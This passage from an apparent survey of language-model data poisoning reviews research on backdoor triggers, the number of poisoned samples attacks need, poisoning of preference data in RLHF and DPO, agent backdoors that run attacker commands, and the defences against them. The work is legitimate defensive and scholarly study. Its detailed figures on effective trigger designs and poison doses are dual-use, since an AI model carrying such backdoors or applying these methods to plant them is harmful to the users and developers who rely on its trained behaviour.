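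Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on availability in language models in *Setting the Trap*. They took RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, and sentences from film reviews, and poisoned 5% of the data with either a meaningless word or a biblical writing style. They froze the model and trained small probes on the output of each layer. Probes on the lowest layers fitted the poisoned examples almost perfectly but did much worse on ordinary ones. Lower layers mostly represent words, phrases and syntax, while the meaning needed to judge sentiment emerges in higher layers. Triggers are therefore available at lower layers than sentiment is, at least when they alter wording or style.

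### Defences that exploit the ease of triggers

If a model learns poisoned examples first, a developer can use the order of learning to find them. In the isolation stage of Li and colleagues' method, whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, the training program reverses the update to push the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the example's label a probability of about 61%. Clean examples stay near this threshold, while poisoned ones fall past it because the network learns them so quickly. After 20 passes, the program sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the unlearning stage, it trains the network to raise its loss on these examples, which breaks the link between the trigger and its label.

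The threshold was essential. For a patch trigger on 10% of CIFAR-10, every picture in the isolated 1% was poisoned when the threshold was used, but only 26% were without it, because after 20 passes the network had also learned many clean pictures. The unlearning was just as important, because poisoned pictures making up another 9% of the data remained in the training set. Discarding the isolated pictures and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%, whereas unlearning reduced it to 3%.

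The method lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%. Networks trained with the defence averaged 84.8% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 89.1% for networks trained on purely clean data. Li and colleagues describe these accuracies as nearly the same. Undefended networks were less accurate than both.

The method has trouble when a very large or fairly small share of the data is poisoned. With 70% poisoned, two of four attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Small shares are the more realistic problem, since nobody should train on data that is mostly poisoned. Wu and colleagues tested an attack that keeps the correct labels. With 10% of the data poisoned, all 500 pictures the method isolated were poisoned, but with 5% all 500 were clean, so the unlearning stage had nothing useful to unlearn. Li and colleagues had reported complete success against a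 closely related attack with only 1% of the data poisoned. The two groups used different networks and treated cropping and flipping differently, which might explain the disagreement.

Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't avoid the weakness of using easily learned triggers, because a trigger that a model learns slowly will either fail or require more poisoned data. In *BackdoorBench*, however, the network learned the small patch slowly in some settings and the attack still worked, which is evidence against a strict version of this argument. The 2021 paper left open whether an attacker could deliberately design triggers that stay above the loss threshold.

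Tang and colleagues built a defence on the difference between layers. They attach a small extra classifier to one of the model's lowest layers, where it can detect the trigger but not much of the review's meaning. They call it a honeypot, the computer security term for a decoy that attracts attackers. To make it learn mainly from easy examples, they train it with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the example's label and q is a number between 0 and 1. This loss multiplies the usual update by p^q. With q at 0.5, an example at a probability of 0.9 gets three times the weight of one at 0.1, so the honeypot quickly becomes confident about the poisoned examples and learns little from the rest.

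The main model then learns less from examples on which the honeypot has a low loss. For each example, the program divides the honeypot's loss by the main model's recent average loss. If that average is 0.6, a poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.02 gets a ratio of 0.03, and an ordinary review with a honeypot loss of 0.66 gets 1.1. The main model doesn't train on examples whose ratio falls below a threshold. As the main model improves on ordinary reviews, its average loss falls and their ratios rise, which widens the gap between the ratios of ordinary and poisoned reviews. After training, the developer removes the honeypot.

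The researchers tested four kinds of trigger on classification tasks with BERT and RoBERTa. They report that attacks succeeded 10 to 40 percentage points less often than with the best earlier defences. For triggers that change style or syntax, which are harder to catch than an inserted word, their defence cut the attack success rate from about 60% to 20%.

The design assumes that shallow features are enough to detect the trigger but not to learn the task. The lowest layers might not detect a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a particular opinion expressed in any wording. If ordinary examples contain strong shallow clues, the honeypot will learn those too, and the main model will lose legitimate training data. In the film data, the main model might ignore any review that calls a film "terrible".

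### Feature strength, and why a trigger looks like any other feature

Legitimate features can also be easy to learn, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no general test can separate them from triggers. They pasted pictures of hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The photographs remained plausible, but adding a hat to other pictures made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". They also found a working trigger in the unaltered dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model answer "tennis ball" because of how the photographs in that class look. An algorithm that receives only the data cannot determine whether an attacker added the hats or the cats were photographed wearing them.

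Every defence must therefore assume something about the data or the attack, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Some methods assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, but attackers have designed triggers that avoid this clustering. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones, but poisoned examples with correct labels can help.

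Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. To define strength, they treat a feature as a function that is 1 if an input has the feature and 0 if not. They then ask how much one more training example with the feature would change the model:

g(k) = the average output on examples with the feature, when exactly k training examples have it

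s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here s(k) is the feature's strength at k. The output is a margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the example's label over the alternatives. The average covers many models trained on random subsets that leave out the example. For simplicity, suppose the output is a probability. If models trained with ten poisoned reviews give a triggered review a 0.40 probability of being positive, and models trained with eleven give it 0.46, the word's strength at ten is 0.06. Strength depends on both availability and predictivity, because one more example changes little if the model can't detect the feature or if examples with the feature have conflicting labels.

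Measuring this directly requires knowing the trigger. The researchers instead trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear formula that estimates how each training picture affects the output on every other picture. A trigger appears as a group of pictures that strongly support one another's labels. Finding the best such group exactly is computationally intractable, so they ran an approximate search many times and removed the 10% of pictures that turned up most often (20% in one case). In all eight set-ups, networks retrained on the remaining data were about as accurate with the trigger as without it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

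In one set-up the assumption failed at first. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the trigger's estimated strength was close to zero, presumably because the networks had already learned it fully and further examples added nothing. When the researchers trained on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, so that each contained fewer poisoned pictures, the strength reappeared. A very effective trigger can therefore look weak if the measurement starts after its effect has levelled off. A more basic limit is the number of models the method requires, since nobody can train 100,000 large language models to inspect one data set.

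If the defence's assumption is false, some other feature in the data is a better trigger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues use this to justify the assumption, since a defender would then have no reason to single out the planted trigger. A developer who wants to keep legitimate features may find this argument less reassuring, because the strongest feature in clean data is one the model should learn.

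### The number of poisoned examples an attack needs

An attacker needs to know how large k has to be. Researchers had often expressed this as a share of the training data. If the required k were a fixed share, large models would be safer, because even a tiny share of their training data would be more text than an attacker could plausibly place.

The two-weight model gives a reason to doubt this. Let the planted feature be 4 if a review contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that the ordinary reviews keep the intended weight at 1. A poisoned negative review then starts with an output of −1 and a target of +1. If each step changes a weight by 0.01 times the error times the number that the weight multiplies, each poisoned review removes 16% of the remaining error. After four of them, the model classifies a negative review with the word as positive. Ordinary reviews multiply the planted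 weight by zero, so they leave it unchanged however many there are. If the planted feature were the same size as the intended one, the attack would take 69 poisoned reviews. The number required depends on how available the trigger is and on the size of the training steps, not on the amount of clean data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found almost the same in real language models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish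 after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They ran each condition three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was over 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same share of tokens at every model size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

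The larger models also had more training data, so two effects could have cancelled out, with clean data diluting the poison and larger models learning more from each example. The runs with half and double the data help to separate these effects because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. The result still depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. The success of a second attack, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. In that experiment, poisoned samples had less effect when many were packed into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

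The isolation defence, as Li and colleagues designed it, does not work against such small doses. The fastest-learned 1% of a pretraining set would be almost entirely clean text, and when a model trains on each document only once, a developer cannot compare losses across passes.

#### Fine-tuning experiments

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, to comply when the request contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, the data included another harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These examples teach the model to keep refusing when the trigger is absent. The rest of the data consisted of harmless instructions.

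Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the total number of training examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. According to a formula the researchers fitted to their results, the attack would succeed half the time with about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and with none that lacked it. It also complied with 7% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger.

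General ability tests would not have exposed the attack. On easy science questions, this model's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% after fine-tuning, but a model fine-tuned on the same amount of data without poison fell further, to 50%. The harmless data contained no multiple-choice questions, and both models had become less likely to answer with a letter.

Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, gave similar results. A language-switching attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Reducing the rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A low learning rate therefore makes the attack harder, but it also slows learning of the intended task.

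The order of the data mattered in ways that the two-weight model doesn't predict. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through training. When it all came at the start, later clean examples weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the success rate was close to zero. So clean examples affect the trigger in a real network, presumably because they change parameters that the planted behaviour also uses. Putting the poison at the end worked with 100 or more examples, provided the learning rate had not already dropped. It failed with 20, although 20 at the start had left a detectable backdoor. The researchers have no good explanation, but suspect that fine-tuning on harmless data had made the planted behaviour harder to learn.

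### Why an earlier experiment found larger models harder to poison

Two years earlier, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had concluded in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* that larger models need more poison. They fine-tuned three sizes of LLaMA on 16,000 examples to name the emotion in a short message. In their judgement, the attack became reliable at 3% poison (480 examples) for the model with 7 billion parameters, 5% (800) for 13 billion and 10% (1,600) for 30 billion.

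| Poisoned examples | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (160) | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% (480) | 100% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% (800) | 98.3% | 100% | 50.3% |
| 10% (1,600) | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 15% (2,400) | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

These success rates support the conclusion only weakly. At the lowest dose, both larger models were *easier* to attack than the smallest. The success rate on the largest model was 96.5% with 480 poisoned examples, and the claim that it needs 1,600 is based on the drop to 50.3% at 800, which could be the result of an unlucky training run.

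The trigger was also harder to learn than the one Souly and colleagues used. It consisted of two common words, one in the instruction and one in the message, and the planted label was correct only if both were in the right place. To teach this, Huang and colleagues added five sets of counterexamples, each as large as the poisoned set, with one word missing or the words in the wrong places. At a dose of 3%, another 15% of the data taught the model when not to give the planted label. With 160 poisoned examples, the largest model gave the planted label to 39% of messages that contained only the word meant for the message, but with 480 this fell to 0.2%. The model had apparently learned an easier rule first and needed more examples to learn the full one. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can also overlearn the counterexamples and stop responding to the trigger, which might explain the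 drop at 800.

The data set was always the same size, so the experiment can't show whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of poisoned examples or a fixed number. It compared models of different sizes in fine-tuning, whereas Souly and colleagues did so only in pretraining. The two results are compatible if the number of examples needed is about the same at every model size for simple triggers but not for complicated ones. However, Souly and colleagues also cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found larger models more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. There is little evidence that larger models are more resistant, and it remains largely unknown how the number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the trigger or the behaviour.

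### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining data affects users only if it survives the training that turns the model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues tested this by training their language-switching models further on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the pretrained model with 6.9 billion parameters, the rate fell almost to zero. This training directly opposed the planted behaviour by teaching the models to answer in English when they might have used German.

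Earlier results on whether backdoors survive later training were mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly didn't. They also cite Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), who planted backdoors through fine-tuning rather than pretraining data and found that they survived safety training best in larger models.

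In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor from pretraining through post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. The trigger was either a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, or ordinary-looking text that a user's own request might contain.

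The most effective poisoned documents described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the figures look high. A rate of 92.7% is compatible with a success rate of about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% with about 0.35%. These lower rates may still be enough for an attacker, because a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

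Later training hardly weakened the ordinary-text backdoor in the largest model. The rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. None of these stages trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, which probably helps explain the contrast with the language-switching experiment. When the poisoned documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant reacts to the trigger, the final rates for the largest model were only 3.2% and 0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites an imitated response but doesn't correct what the model has come to treat as a fact.

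All three models were trained on the same data, so the rise with size can't come from more poisoned documents, and it is evidence against the idea that bigger models resist poisoning. But the poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that had been enough for gibberish. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts, compared with 20.0% for a model trained with the same random seed on the full amount. Planting a simple behaviour in pretraining may take a few hundred documents, while planting a more complex one that reliably survives the training that turns a model into an agent may take many thousands.

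## Features planted in human preference data

A poisoned example in supervised fine-tuning contains the answer the attacker wants, so the model only has to learn to reproduce it. Preference data instead consist of comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train models towards aims that are hard to state as rules, such as being helpful without being harmful. Hiring people to compare answers is expensive, so many developers use public datasets. An attacker could add comparisons to a public dataset, or take a job as an annotator and choose the worse answers.

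### From comparisons to rewards

In the classic version of RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1.39 points raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 80%, and a lead of 3.89 raises it to 98%. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is a response's score and σ is the logistic function. This raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

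Suppose the film studio's agent gets access to 1,000 pairs of answers to questions about what to watch. In 50 pairs, the agent writes the studio's name into the preferred answer. No other answer mentions it, and the two answers in each of the 50 pairs are otherwise equally good. Only the name can account for these preferences, so the reward model learns to give points for it. The longer training lasts, the more points it gives, because no finite score brings the loss to zero. If training stops when the model is 98% sure of these 50 preferences, the name adds 3.89 points to an answer's score. A mediocre answer that names the studio would then beat an answer that is 2 points better but doesn't name it.

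The other 950 pairs don't correct this, because neither answer in those pairs contains the name. Counterexamples would limit the name's value. If the answer with the name had won 40 of the 50 comparisons and lost 10, the value would settle at 1.39 points.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty with weight β keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. If the starting model names the studio in one answer in 1,000 and naming it adds 3.89 points to the score, the share of answers that name it rises to about 5% with β = 1 and 71% with β = 0.5.

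Real training has to approach this solution by sampling answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. Even if the program samples 32 answers to every prompt, only about 3% of prompts will yield an answer that names the studio. The attack can therefore fail because the reward model may not learn to reward the planted feature, or because the language model may not learn to produce it. If the planted feature is a trigger in the prompt, the language model has to learn to respond to it instead.

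Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It rearranges the ideal solution so that the language model's own probabilities supply the score: r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability the model now gives answer y and π₀(y) is the probability it gave at the start. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

−log σ( β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ).

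The DPO loss depends only on the difference between its terms for the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely, the loss still falls. So DPO can also leave a gap between learning a preference and acting on it.

### Poisoned reward models and the models they train

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured the two steps separately. They used about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. In some, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer counted as preferred. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the answer people had originally preferred.

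| Poisoned pairs | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The unpoisoned model agrees with people on only 73% of pairs, so completely reversing its preferences would lower agreement to about 27%. The 212 poisoned pairs produced about two-thirds of that drop, which a test without the trigger would not have revealed.

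The language model was much harder to poison than the reward model. After PPO, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave harmful answers to triggered prompts only when at least 5% of the preference pairs, about 2,100, were poisoned. The reward model was reversed almost as thoroughly at 4% as at 5%, so something besides its accuracy must have limited the attack. Rando and Tramèr point out that an attacker can't write the answers that PPO reinforces. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates wrong labels because honest annotators often disagree.

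Running PPO twice over the prompts made the attack work with 3% of the data poisoned, though less well than a single run with 5%. Rando and Tramèr think this suggests that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But the second run repeated the same prompts, and the reward model was still trained on data that was only 3% poisoned. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who argue for reporting the number of poisoned examples instead of their share.

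Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, planted a feature closer to the studio's name, without a trigger. They wanted a model to mention a particular company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably. They tried six targets with both sentiments on two public collections of preference data, making 24 combinations. They poisoned 3,500 pairs in one collection (1%) and 2,000 in the other (4.6%).

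The poisoned reward models scored the planted answers higher than the human-preferred answers in 80% to 95% of comparisons on average, depending on the collection and sentiment. The poison didn't cause all of this preference, since clean reward models also scored the planted answers higher 62% to 67% of the time on one collection, taken from Reddit. This may be because another language model had written the planted answers and they read better than the originals.

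The researchers trained the language model in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of top-scoring answers, and 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant favourable mentions, almost every answer ended up containing one, whatever the question. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or less.

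Every attack succeeded when the model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples before the first round. If mentions were spread evenly over prompts, a rate of 5.3% would put at least one among the 32 samples for about 82% of prompts, so the reward model would usually have a sample with the mention to select. The models reached such rates partly because Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put planted answers into the supervised training data, so the attacks' success can't be credited to the preference data alone.

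Some features don't need this help because every answer has them to some degree. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) raised the reward for length by swapping the labels of 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer. The clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%, so the poisoned model was roughly indifferent to length. Yet after PPO the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than the clean model's. A fairly small change in the reward model produced a large change in behaviour, presumably because there were both longer and shorter answers for PPO to reinforce or discourage from the start.

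### Poisoning without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, and early tests suggested that this makes it easier to poison. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used the same dataset as Rando and Tramèr and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of triggered answers from 1 to 5. With 4% of pairs poisoned at random, Llama 2 reached a rating of 3.43 after five passes through the data. Poisoning 0.5%, about 212 pairs, gave almost the same rating, 3.42, when the researchers chose the pairs that had the most influence on a cleanly trained copy of the model. An attacker would need such a copy, and the most influential pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for two other models.

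The trigger was responsible for most of this efficiency. When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding a trigger, they had to poison 25% of the data, even with carefully selected pairs, to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random. Swapped labels contradict the clean pairs unless they are tied to a trigger. This may also explain why theoretical results have been less encouraging for attackers. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), Nika and colleagues (2025) proved that misleading a model by adding poisoned pairs may take many of them.

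The trigger can be a tone instead of a fixed phrase. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an angry tone in violent requests as the trigger for harmful answers. They chose a varied set of angry expressions for the poisoned pairs, and the backdoor generalised to wordings outside the training data better than backdoors based on fixed phrases.

The same share of planted data can affect different models very differently. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models on data in which 3% of the pairs rewarded mentioning a certain name or topic after a trigger. Averaged over four targets, such mentions rose by 82 percentage points in one model with 14 billion parameters and by less than one point in another with 9 billion. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The larger Llama 2 model was less affected than the smaller one, but the Qwen 2.5 model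 with 14 billion parameters was far more vulnerable than the one with half a billion.

Wu, Hong and colleagues directly examined the gap between preference and behaviour in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026). The paper is more broadly about poisoned data that also raise a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use the data. In the DPO test, 10% of the pairs were about AI, and the preferred answer in each of these expressed an unprompted negative view of it.

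| Model | Poisoned training pairs with the preferred answer more likely: before → after | New AI prompts with a negative answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Both models had learned the preference in nearly all the pairs they trained on, but acted on it much less often when answering new questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because DPO focuses on relative probabilities. This fits the formula, because a model can lower the loss by making the rejected answers very unlikely without making negative answers common.

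However, the first measurement uses given answers to training prompts, while the second uses the models' own answers to new prompts. A model that had only memorised the training pairs would also do well on the first and badly on the second. Measuring the preference on new pairs, or generating answers to the training prompts, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The gap may also depend on how long training lasts and how the model behaved before it. Wu and colleagues trained for only one pass, and each result comes from a single run. In Pathmanathan's experiments, the harmfulness rating at 4% random poison rose from 2.45 after two passes to 3.43 after five. It may be easier to train a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse than to volunteer an opinion it almost never expressed before.

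### Poison in more than one training stage

Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning before preference training, and the data for the two stages may come from different places. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for both stages. Their supervised data included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 90 of these refusals (2%) with harmful answers to requests containing a trigger was enough to make the attack succeed more than 90% of the time before preference training.

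Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then brought the success rate close to zero. Sanderson and colleagues used pairs in which the less harmful answer was preferred, so this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, unlike the preference training that left Hu and colleagues' backdoor intact.

But the backdoor had not disappeared completely. Poisoning the preference data as well brought it back with fewer poisoned pairs than an attack on the preference data alone would have needed. The table shows results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with DPO. The pair counts assume a total of about 42,500 pairs.

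| Poisoned refusals in the supervised data | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 850) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (about 425) | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare attacks with the same total budget of 1.5%, either all in the preference data or split between the stages. Because the percentages refer to data sets of very different sizes, the split attack used about 450 examples, while the attack on preference data alone used about 640. Splitting was therefore more efficient than the percentages suggest.

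With a reward model and PPO, the two kinds of poison worked only together. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, but it led to many harmful answers in the larger models when 2% of the refusals were poisoned too. The preference poison probably had so little effect alone because, as with rare mentions in *Best-of-Venom*, a model trained on thousands of refusals almost never gives a harmful answer for the poisoned reward model to reinforce. Even the combination failed on the smallest model, and it also failed when the researchers added a clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages.

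This partly conflicts with Rando and Tramèr, who also left the poisoned pairs in their supervised data but reported that the attack works without them. Their starting model had learned from ordinary conversations instead of a large set of refusals, which might explain the different result.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each stage separately underestimates the risk. A developer who checked the model after supervised training could find the backdoor only by trying the trigger, and one who checked it after clean preference training might think it was gone.

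### Detecting poisoned pairs and limiting their effect

Developers can try to catch poisoned pairs by flagging those in which a reward model gives the preferred answer an unusually low score, but in at least one setting this does little better than chance. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that, in experiments with image generators, such detectors found at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs when the developer accepted false alarms on 5% of clean ones. Planted answers don't have to be bad, and those in *Best-of-Venom* closely resembled the originals.

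Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look inside the reward model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many separate features, most of which are inactive at any time. They select features that respond differently to preferred and rejected answers and that another language model rates as relevant to safety. Removing the answer pairs that scored worst on 32 such features improved the reward model's safety score. An attacker could use the same ranking, because swapping the labels of a few of the best-scoring pairs considerably reduced safety with little effect on ordinary conversation. The method finds only the kinds of feature a developer looks for, so a search for safety features could miss the name of a film studio.

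Other methods limit the harm without identifying the poisoned pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analyse a simplified DPO model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. If v is the difference between the two answers' features, swapping a pair's label changes its gradient by βv, whatever the model has learned so far. The developer can therefore calculate before training which pairs would do the most harm if swapped. If an attacker may have swapped up to K labels, the method removes the K pairs that could have the largest effect, or gives them less weight.

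This mathematically limits the remaining damage, but it also loses clean pairs whose answers differ greatly, which may be the most informative ones. The guarantee covers swapped labels but not edited answers, and it applies to the simplified model. The researchers have tried the method on small nonlinear models, but not yet on large language models.

Separating the data sources may be more practical. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank a poisoned language model's answers, the reward model seldom selected the planted answers until they were the majority. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the supervised data, so that an attacker would have to poison both datasets.

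### Automatic checks and live feedback

Some training doesn't use human preferences. For maths problems and programming tasks, a program can check the answer. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, the program scores them, and training reinforces those that did better than the group's average. Sanderson and colleagues point out that no outsiders supply preference labels in this process, so an attacker has none to swap. Naming a film studio doesn't raise an answer's score if the program checks only the final number.

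Automatic checks remove preference labels as an entry point for poisoning, but others remain unless the developer runs the whole process. Blagoev and colleagues (2025) poisoned GRPO in a decentralised set-up where untrusted machines generated some of the answers. Prompts can also come from outside. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor with about 200 poisoned prompts without altering the checker. Automatic checks are also of little use for qualities such as tactfulness, which a program can't easily verify.

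The trials with human preferences leave out several factors that could make real attacks easier or harder. Most used fixed public collections, whose answers came from models other than the one being trained. A large developer may instead keep collecting new comparisons of its current model's answers as the model changes. Honest annotators could then mark down a planted behaviour as soon as it appeared, though they would rarely see one that needs a secret trigger. An attacker could also choose prompts that work on the current model. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that PPO used the same prompts as the reward model, so the poisoned prompts could influence training twice.

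User feedback may be the easiest source of fresh training data for an attacker to reach. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested an attack by users who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers. These users can't write the answer they want the model to learn, so they choose prompts that sometimes produce it and rate it highly when it appears. Hundreds of ratings measurably changed the model, and the change persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary feedback. The behaviour also appeared on normal prompts, so ratings from a few users could change the answers that everyone gets.

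## Training prompts that ask for the unwanted trait

In inoculation prompting, a curator plants a feature to keep a behaviour out of the model, whereas an attacker plants one to add a behaviour. The curator's feature is an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and it can appear openly in every training example because the curator isn't trying to deceive anyone.

The method suits data in which wanted and unwanted traits appear in the same examples. A curator can delete a few bad examples, but if almost every example has the unwanted trait, deleting them leaves too little to learn from, and rewriting them may take too much work.

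### Spanish answers in capital letters

In the maths data of Tan and colleagues, every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 also wrote this way in everyday conversation. To teach the capitals but not the Spanish, a curator first finds an instruction that makes the model answer in Spanish without any fine-tuning. The curator then adds this instruction to every system prompt (the text a developer places before a conversation) and fine-tunes as usual, without changing the problems or answers.

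Tan and colleagues inoculated a model by telling it during training to speak Spanish. When tested without that instruction, the model didn't speak Spanish but still often used capitals. When they instead told the model during training to capitalise, it later spoke Spanish and used almost no capitals. The training answers were the same in both runs, so the instruction determined which trait carried over.

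The method had a drawback in GPT-4.1, which used capitals less often after inoculation against Spanish than after ordinary training. This drop did not occur in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model.

Tan and colleagues also trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40% after training. When they added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. This *selective inoculation* requires the curator to know which examples have the unwanted trait.

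### Harmful traits and a planted correlation

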